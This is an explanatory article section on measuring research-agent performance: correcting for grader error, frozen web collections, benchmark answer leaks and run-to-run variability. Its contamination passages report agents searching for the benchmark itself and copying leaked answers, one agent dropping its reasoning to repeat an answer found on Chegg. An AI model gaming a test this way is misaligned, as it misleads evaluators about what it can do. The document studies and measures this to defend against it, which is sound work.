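If people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, a team can estimate how far its mistakes have shifted the score. The estimate requires the grader's sensitivity, *s*, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, *c*, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In *Beyond Case Law*, *s* was 85% and *c* was 97%.

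Let *a* be the true share of correct answers. The grader accepts a share *s* of these, and it also accepts a share 1 − *c* of the wrong answers. The observed score *q* is therefore

*q* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a grader with *s* = 0.97 and *c* = 0.95 gives an agent 60%, the corrected accuracy is 0.55/0.92, or 59.8%. If it gives an agent 20%, the corrected figure is 0.15/0.92, or 16.3%.

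The grader's score is almost exactly right for the agent at 60%, because the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it rejects nearly cancel out. It overstates the weaker agent's score by nearly four points, because that agent gives many more wrong answers that the grader could accept by mistake. For strong agents, the grader understates the score, and correcting for this would raise a score of 93% to 95.7%.

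The correction works only under certain conditions:

- *s* + *c* must be greater than 1, so that the grader is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.
- The team must estimate *s* and *c* with the same grader and instructions that it uses in the test, and on similar questions.
- The grader's chance of a mistake must depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on which agent wrote it or how.

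The sample that people check does not need to have the same share of correct answers as the test, so a team can reuse an old sample after its agent has improved. Lee and colleagues prefer this method to several alternatives for that reason.

### How the correction widens the interval

The estimates of *s* and *c* have errors of their own, which add to the uncertainty in the score. Suppose the test has *n* questions with one attempt at each, and people have checked *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong answers. Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected accuracy as

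√[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *a*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1).

The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and the other two are the uncertainty from *c* and *s*. Dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 makes all three terms larger, and they can become very large if the grader is poor.

For a score of 60% on 900 questions, the uncorrected 95% interval extends 3.2 points on each side. With the grader from the example, the corrected interval would extend 3.5 points if *s* and *c* were known exactly, and 5.4 points if the team estimated them from 60 correct and 40 wrong answers. Five times as many checks would reduce this to 3.9 points. On a test of 50 questions, the first term is so large that estimating *s* and *c* from 100 checks adds only half a point on each side.

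Small samples need one more adjustment. If the grader rejects all 40 wrong answers that people have checked, the estimate of *c* is 100%, and the formula treats that estimate as certain. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the interval, which lowers the estimate to 41/42, or 97.6%.

### When the grader treats two agents differently

Suppose two agents are both right 60% of the time. One writes short, plain answers, and the grader accepts 97% of its correct ones. The other puts its answers inside long explanations, and the grader accepts only 90% of its correct ones. If the grader rejects 95% of wrong answers from each agent, the observed scores are 60.2% and 56.0%. Correcting both scores with the first agent's rates gives 60.0% and 55.4%. This widens the gap from 4.2 points to 4.6, even though the agents are equally accurate.

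This happens because a shared correction divides the gap between two scores by *s* + *c* − 1. This can widen the gap but never reverse it, so if the grader has put the wrong agent ahead, the correction will increase that agent's lead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case among biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a grader based on Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader was especially bad at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers. *s* + *c* − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen and 0.92 in the example above.

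Good graders show much smaller differences. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators checked GPT-5.6 Sol's grading of four models, including itself. GPT-5.6 Sol overstated the share of complete answers by 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 2.0 points for itself. The ranking stayed the same, but a bias of this size could reverse the order of two agents scoring within a point of each other.

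The remedy is to have people check a separate sample of each agent's answers, which doubles the work when comparing two agents. Even then, the standard formula could not show which model was better in the biology comparison, because its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with the PPI++ method, which starts from the human grades for each model's own answers and uses the model grader only to refine them. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

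## What the agent can find: the live web, frozen collections and leaked answers

When an agent searches the live web, its score depends partly on what the search tool returns that day. Suppose the newspaper that published the obituary of Ilse Marn, the invented botanist, puts it behind a paywall. The question and label stay the same, but the agent can no longer open the page it needs. If a local historian later writes a blog post that mentions her moss, her school and her brother, a single search may be enough to find the answer. If two agents try the question six months apart, their scores may therefore differ only because the web has changed.

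Chen and colleagues point out that commercial search services also don't disclose how they rank pages and may change their methods over time. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), which describes a free search environment for testing agents, raises the same objection. Benchmark answers also spread across the web once a benchmark is public. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Han and colleagues that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam had leaked on one site alone, Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets and models.

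### A fixed set of documents

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a frozen collection of 100,195 documents. For each of its 830 questions, the collection holds about six documents that annotators confirmed as evidence for the clues, and about three of these contain the answer.

Chen and colleagues also added distractors, which are documents that resemble the evidence but don't support the answer, because a collection of only useful documents would be too easy to search. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then ran each query on Google and downloaded up to 100 of its results. This added an average of 76 distractors per question.

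With the documents fixed, a team can change only the search program. Chen and colleagues compared several programs, including BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that converts texts into lists of numbers, so it can match a query with a document that expresses the same idea in other words. The table shows some of their 2025 results.

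| Agent's model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.86% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better search program, added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 but lower with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With live Google search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, between its two scores on the frozen collection.

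Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the better search program. Most of its wrong answers when searching therefore came from not finding the evidence.

Searching the frozen collection is less realistic than searching the live web. The collection always contains the evidence, because Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which they could not collect any. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of five documents. For 13.5% of questions, the answer appears only after that point in every document annotators marked as containing it. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

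The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues expanded it to 9.8 million documents. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the search program, Search-R1's score fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and that of another model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With BM25, both models' scores rose slightly. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was still the better search program, which supports using the small collection to compare search programs. But Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B made fewer than two searches per question, so the test is weak evidence about an agent like GPT-5, which made more than 20.

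### Stored copies of the web

FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench stays closer to an ordinary web search. Bosse and colleagues built a system called RetroSearch, which handles each query in four steps:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It removes every result for which it has no stored page, after also checking Common Crawl, a public web archive.
3. A language model writes new snippets from the stored pages.
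4. It returns the remaining results in Google's usual format.

When the agent opens a result, it receives the stored copy. Bosse and colleagues saved about 10,000 pages for a typical question that asks an agent to judge a claim, and about 111,000 for one that asks it to gather evidence.

RetroSearch freezes the pages, but the first step of its search uses live Google results. If Google stops listing a page, an agent can no longer find it by searching, even though the page is still in the store. Bosse and colleagues recognise that the live ranking could influence agents but assume the effect is small.

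They tested eleven models both ways, with two attempts per question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.39 on the live web and 0.35 with stored pages. Nine of the eleven models scored lower with stored pages, so the store probably lacks some useful pages. The ranking was broadly similar, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.48 to 0.45 on the live web and trailed it by 0.39 to 0.46 with stored pages. With only 89 questions, a reversal like this could easily be chance.

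Missing pages can also make a question easier. Bosse and colleagues note that it is much easier to predict how an agent will reach the right answer than the many ways it could reach a wrong one, so a store is more likely to lack the misleading pages. Stored pages also load reliably, while live websites can go down or block automated visitors. FutureSearch could not connect commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research to RetroSearch, so it tested them on the live web.

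### Three grades of search-time contamination

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds benchmark questions or answers on the web during a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide it into three grades:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include an address associated with a benchmark or its sources, such as a dataset's page on Hugging Face. The agent has not yet opened the page.
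- **Question context.** The agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer.** The agent retrieves both the question and its recorded answer.

Wang and colleagues show one attempt in which Tongyi DeepResearch was reasoning through a medical question when it opened a page on the study site Chegg that contained the question and its answer. It abandoned its reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

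Pang and colleagues found that agents also read leaked answers in research papers, published trajectories of other agents, and a GitHub discussion about a misspelled BrowseComp label. Some agents infer from a question's style that it belongs to a benchmark and search for the benchmark itself. Seeing a leaked answer doesn't always change the outcome. One agent had already found the years an author worked as a probation officer from independent sources before it saw the leaked answer.

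Wang and colleagues use a different detector for each grade. For metadata, they match web addresses against a list of sites and keywords. The keywords include common words such as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could match. For question context, they measure the longest stretch of text that the question shares with the retrieved content. For explicit answers, they ask a language model whether the content contains both the exact question and its answer. In human checks of this last detector, about 95% of the cases it flagged on one question set were correct. On another set, every case it flagged was correct, but it missed one leak in six.

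### Comparing contaminated questions with clean ones

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. In the table, "contaminated" means that the search results contained at least the benchmark's metadata. HLE-149 is a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Question set | Questions | Share with an explicit answer leak | Accuracy on clean questions | Accuracy on contaminated questions |
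|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

Contamination can reportedly inflate a score by up to 4 points. This figure appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on the uncontaminated ones.

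Wang and colleagues can attribute that difference to leaks only by assuming that the clean and contaminated questions are equally difficult. The results for MedQA and MedMCQA cast doubt on this assumption. The agent did worse on the contaminated questions in both sets, which by the same reasoning would mean that leaks lowered its scores. It is more likely that the contaminated questions were harder. An agent tends to search for longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across a benchmark page. Contaminated questions could also be easier, because the most widely copied questions may be familiar to the model.

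The HLE-149 result has two further weaknesses. The agent saw an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks could have raised its overall score by at most 2.0 points. The groups are also small. The agent correctly answered 16 of 77 clean questions and 21 of 72 contaminated ones. The 8.4-point difference has a 95% interval from about −5 to +22, so it could be due to chance.

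On MedMCQA, the same comparison may hide a larger effect. The agent saw an explicit answer to 507 questions and got about 95% of them right. If it would otherwise have scored 90.2% on them, as it did on the clean questions, the leaks added 1.1 points to its overall score. If it would otherwise have scored 72.5%, its accuracy on the whole set without web search, they added 5.4 points. The results don't show which estimate is closer.

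Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's tentative answers before and after it saw a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79%. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise, because the questions were the same before and after. But they counted a step with no tentative answer as wrong, which makes the "before" figure too low.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so leaks could raise its score only slightly. Restricting an agent to specialist sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on MedQA but had them on most of the 100 PubMedQA questions tested (the paper gives both 65% and 78%), because PubMedQA's questions come from research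 articles that Valyu can search.

### Rerunning agents with the leaks blocked

Pang and colleagues used a stronger design. They first identified the attempts in which an agent retrieved benchmark material, then measured accuracy again with the leaks blocked. To find these attempts, they used text patterns to flag suspicious requests and a language model to check whether the returned content matched the question. Their software blocks known benchmark pages on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and any address that contains a benchmark's name. It filters search queries and results by the same rules, and stops agents from reading local answer files.

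This compares each agent with itself on the same questions, so the leaked and clean questions don't have to be equally hard.

| Agent | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking | Attempts with leaks | Accuracy on leaked questions, before and after blocking | Measured overall fall (points) | Estimate from comparison with clean questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 63.4% → 58.3% | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
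| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% → 65.9% | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% → 69.6% | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% → 70.8% | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Apodex-mini | 64.2% → 64.1% | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If blocking affects only the leaked questions, the overall fall in accuracy should equal the share of leaked attempts multiplied by the accuracy lost on them. For Agents-A1, accuracy on leaked questions fell by 45.1 points. The predicted overall fall is therefore 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points, which matches the fall that Pang and colleagues report. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the prediction is 0.021 × 25.9 = 0.5 points, which also matches the reported fall. The other three results agree with the predictions to within 0.2 points.

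The last column applies the method of Wang and colleagues to the same data. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% overall and 91.6% on the 11.2% of questions that were leaked, so its accuracy on the clean ones was (63.4 − 0.112 × 91.6) / 0.888, or 59.8%. Subtracting this from the overall score gives an estimated inflation of 3.6 points, well below the measured 5.1. The estimate is too low because the leaked questions were harder than the clean ones. Agents-A1 got only 46.5% of the leaked questions right when the leaks were blocked.

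For Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1, the leaked questions were easier than the rest, so the estimate is too high. A comparison with clean questions can therefore be wrong in either direction.

Blocking did not change the five agents' ranking, but it widened Apodex-mini's lead over Agents-A1 from 0.8 to 5.8 points. Leaks can distort a comparison even when they barely affect one of the two agents.

The smaller drops in score are uncertain. On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, a leak rate of 3.3% is about 42 questions, and Apodex-mini got only two fewer of them right after blocking. An ordinary second run could easily produce that difference. Blocking also covers only the sites and names in its rules, so an answer on a study site or forum could still get through. The true inflation would then be larger.

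### Answers known without searching

Blocking websites doesn't remove answers that a model learned in training. Researchers usually measure these with a no-search control, in which the model answers the same questions without any tools. In this test, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions correctly, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%.

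A model that answers correctly without searching may have trained on the benchmark, or it may know enough about the subject to work out who or what the clues describe. Pang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Either way, the question doesn't test whether the agent can find something it doesn't know.

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5, but it isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 28%. Each model had four attempts at each question, was told to make its best guess, and was credited with solving the question if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 11%, if it got each solved question right only once.

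The control shows how much search adds to a score. By the same four-attempt measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% without tools to 69.8% with them, and MiniMax M2.5 rose from 44.5% to 73.0%. MiniMax scored higher with tools, but search added 49 points to DeepSeek's score and only 29 to MiniMax's.

The two gains aren't quite a fair comparison either, since MiniMax had less room to improve. Let *K* be the share of questions a model answers without tools and *S* the share it answers with them. If the model keeps all the answers it already knew, the share of the remaining questions that it solves by searching is

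(*S* − *K*) / (1 − *K*).

This gives 62% for DeepSeek and 51% for MiniMax, so on the questions each model could not answer from memory, DeepSeek did better.

Some kinds of question hardly test search. On Deep Research Bench, Bosse and colleagues found that models without tools averaged 0.61 at judging whether claims were true, compared with 0.62 for agents on the live web. The models without tools almost always failed on questions that required deriving a number or gathering evidence.

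A model can also use partial knowledge to guess a likely answer and then search only to confirm it. Fan and colleagues tested how much agents rely on this by removing all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search and the evidence was missing. They conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and do worse when they can't.

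The instructions may explain part of this drop. Models were told to commit to their best guess in the test without tools, but to do rigorous research and cross-check several sources in the test with search. An agent that gave no answer for lack of evidence would lose points, even though a user might prefer no answer to an unsupported guess.

### New, private and future questions

Asking about recent events is one way to avoid questions whose answers a model has memorized. Each of the 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Fan and colleagues found these facts in databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. They left out major events, which models may learn about within days through further training. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and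 dropped a question if they could replace all of it.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of prior knowledge, because people found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones.

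Prior knowledge probably explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. GLM 5.1's score fell by 34 points, although the model had solved only 23% of BrowseComp-Plus questions in four attempts without tools. Partial knowledge could account for some of the rest. The new questions may also be harder for agents in ways that don't affect people, for example if the questions depend on pages that the agents' tools read badly.

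New questions also become less useful as they get older. LiveBrowseComp is public, so later models may train on its answers and agents may find them on the web. Replacing the questions regularly would solve this, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their process is expensive and hard to scale up. Changing the questions would also make an agent's scores harder to compare over time.

Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely, which is why Bosse and colleagues published only eight sample questions from Deep Research Bench. But it also prevents outsiders from doing the kind of label checks that Chen and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, did for BrowseComp. A model may also already know the underlying facts, so a private set still needs a control run without search.

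Questions about future events protect better against leaked answers, because nobody has the answer yet. But the team has to wait for the events before it can score the agents. FutureSearch avoids the wait with BTF-3, a set of 2,386 forecasting questions about events whose outcomes are already known. Agents research the questions in a frozen copy of the web. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that agents can't look up the answers and the team can score forecasts immediately. The method works only if the model's training data also ends before the outcomes were known. Bosse and colleagues warn that newer models will know about events after the date of a stored collection, so teams need to make new collections from time to time.

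For most BTF-3 questions, the agent estimates the probability that an event will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The test measures both research and judgement about uncertain events, so a poor score doesn't show whether an agent missed the relevant pages or misjudged what they implied.

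## Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

An agent can answer a question correctly in one run and get it wrong in the next, even if the question, label, grader and documents stay the same. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran a search agent ten times on each of 739 questions about software products. The agent found the page with the answer in every run for 50.9% of the questions, and in at least one run for 69.4%. So for 18.5% of the questions, about 137, it found the page in some runs and missed it in others.

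### How one word can change the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. That token affects the probabilities the model calculates next, so one different token can affect every later choice.

In a research agent, a difference in wording soon leads to different searches. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at the question about Ilse Marn, the invented botanist. In one it writes "I'll start with the moss" and searches for mosses from volcanic islands. In the other it writes "I'll start with the brother" and searches for Olympic rowers whose sisters were botanists. The searches return different pages, so the agent's next searches differ too. The search for the brother might lead to the obituary within a few steps, while the search for the moss might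 lead to another botanist who fits most of the clues.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent on the same task. The agent had to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over its Paginator, which splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed and looked only there. It had the right file, but it put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

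This case shows how a small difference can spread, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome, because chance also affected every later step. A proper test would restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

### Sampling, search results and failed requests

Some of the randomness is deliberate. Software usually chooses each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

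Small chances of a difference add up quickly over a long text. If two runs had a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each position, their first 100 tokens would be identical only 37% of the time.

Search results add variation from outside the model. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) notes that the same query can return different text extracts, rankings and websites on different days. *QRAE* (2026) ran two versions of a search agent five times on each of four benchmarks, and it also lists the search service as a source of variation, in addition to the model's sampling.

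Agents seem to vary more when they have to search. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested each model three times on organising material into a hierarchy. When the input was fixed, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.43 points on one measure and 2.07 on another. The deviation was higher when the agents had to find the material themselves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found agents generally less consistent on GAIA, which involves the open web, than on τ-bench, where they choose from a more limited set of actions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of search results changing between runs, because an agent that searches also makes more decisions of its own.

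Requests can also fail. A page may load too slowly, or a search service may impose a rate limit, refusing requests after an agent sends too many in a short time. Depending on the harness, the agent then tries again, uses another source or gives up. Failures can stop a team from running some tasks at all. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark when it tested o3 and o4-mini. An hour-long outage during a run can affect many questions at once and can only lower the score, whereas chance differences in wording help on some questions and hurt on others.

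An agent's results can vary between runs even when its environment starts in the same state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in 23 business applications, resetting the applications to the same state before each task. The best score from three attempts was still about 8 points higher, on average, than the score from one.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

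An agent can write different text from one run to the next even at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. The model's probabilities can vary slightly between runs, which can change which token is most likely.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

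A model's calculations contain a vast number of such additions. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 depending on whether it runs alone or in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines that identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent output. An agent's answer can therefore depend partly on how busy the server is.

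The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question at temperature 0. Where the answers diverged, one calculation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

Yuan and colleagues ran each model at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the set-ups. This is large partly because the contest has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point.

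The variation on AIME disappeared when the computer stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16. This uses more computing power, and people who use a model through a company's service usually can't choose the format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, that the same model on the same hardware gave different output in two different 16-bit formats.

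Setting the temperature to 0 can make agents more consistent on short tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models at temperature 0, five times on each of 20 questions, with a fixed set of documents to search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always took the same sequence of actions on a given question. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

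Setting the temperature to 0 may not make agents any more consistent on longer research tasks. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with a hosted model ten times on each of 20 DeepSearchQA questions. Two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at temperature 0 and 62% of the time at temperature 1. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but the agent was clearly far from consistent at temperature 0.

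### 60,000 attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software. For each problem, an agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed.

The study tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, both at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of these twelve settings had ten runs of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs for each setting.

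| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

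The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either figure.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs, and in four it was higher. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so these results don't show that temperature 0 makes agents less consistent. The effect on DeepSWE-preview's accuracy is much clearer, with its score falling by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Testing it at temperature 0 would therefore badly understate how well it works at its recommended setting.

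Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with the nano-agent harness and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Variation between runs can hide a small improvement, but it can't explain a gap of almost 29 points, which came mostly from the harness.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two attempts first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0, so removing the random draw delayed the split but didn't prevent it. An early split in the text doesn't always matter, though, because two attempts can word a thought differently and still take the same action.

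These are coding agents, so the exact figures don't apply to research agents. The basic mechanism does, because a research agent also writes text, acts on it and reads the result. Research agents also have other sources of variation. Live search results change, whereas a coding agent works on a fixed copy of the code. Some research harnesses, including those of Pang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, also summarise or discard part of a long history, and the summary can differ from run to run. Both coding harnesses kept the full history.

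The standard deviations also depend on the number of tasks in the benchmark. With 500 tasks, lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. If the same agents had tried only 50 similar tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would have been about 4.7.

### Where searches split

In the study by Gupta, Bhatia and Li, about 24% of pairs of runs on the same question gave answers that differed in meaning. The team compared the trajectories in each of these 8,092 pairs and recorded the first step at which they differed. In 43.9% of cases, the runs first differed in their searches. The most common single difference, at 20.1%, was the number of searches the agent sent at once in the first round. For example, on a question about administrative and usage reports in a product, one run began with four searches, including one on audit logs, while another began with three on administrative reports and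 report types.

In another 18.0% of cases, the searches matched but the final answers differed. When someone asked what a development sandbox was, one answer said production sandboxes could not be reset, and another said they could be, "with caution".

Counting only the first difference between two runs biases the results towards early steps. If the runs make different numbers of searches and later reason differently about the same page, the searches are counted as the cause, even if they had no effect on the answer.

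Mehta's main experiment also links early splits to errors, but only loosely. It covered 200 questions that require combining facts from two documents, with ten runs for each of four models. Llama's runs had split by the second step on about half of the questions. Its accuracy was 71.7% on those questions and 85.8% on those where the runs split later. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the path. Difficult questions could cause both early splits and wrong answers, so these figures alone don't show that a better first query would help.

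### Raising the temperature of one module at a time

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of each step more directly. They divided an agent into three modules: one writes search queries, one summarises the retrieved pages, and the third, the inference module, reasons about the information gathered so far. They set all the modules to temperature 0, then raised the temperature of one module at one step. If the final answers varied more after a change at step 1 than after the same change at step 3, the timing must have caused the extra variation.

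The researchers used 20 questions from WebWalkerQA, which tests how well agents find information by moving through websites. They ran the agent ten times on each question in every condition. To limit outside variation, they chose a search service designed to return the same results for identical queries and finished all the runs within 50 hours.

One measure of how much answers vary is the chance that two runs give different answers. Suppose six of ten runs answer "1987" and four answer "1989". The answers differ in 6 × 4 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, so the measure is 24/45, or about 0.53. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so an agent that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores 0, which means perfect consistency.

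The table shows this measure when Zhai and colleagues raised one module's temperature to 1.

| Module | Raised at step 1 | Raised at step 2 | Raised at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Inference | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Randomness at step 1 had the largest effect for every module. The same was true at temperature 0.5, although the difference for search queries was only 0.01. This is consistent with the fact that a change at step 1 can affect everything the agent reads afterwards. However, the published results don't include a condition with every module at temperature 0, so they don't show how much the answers would have varied without the added randomness.

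The inference module contributed most to disagreement overall, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Averaged over the three single steps and both temperatures, disagreement was 0.45 for inference and 0.40 for each of the other modules. Twenty questions are too few to establish such a small difference. If disagreement had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, which is plausible, each average would have a standard error of about 0.07. Testing the modules on the same questions cancels some of this error when they are compared, but one or two unusual questions could still change the ranking.

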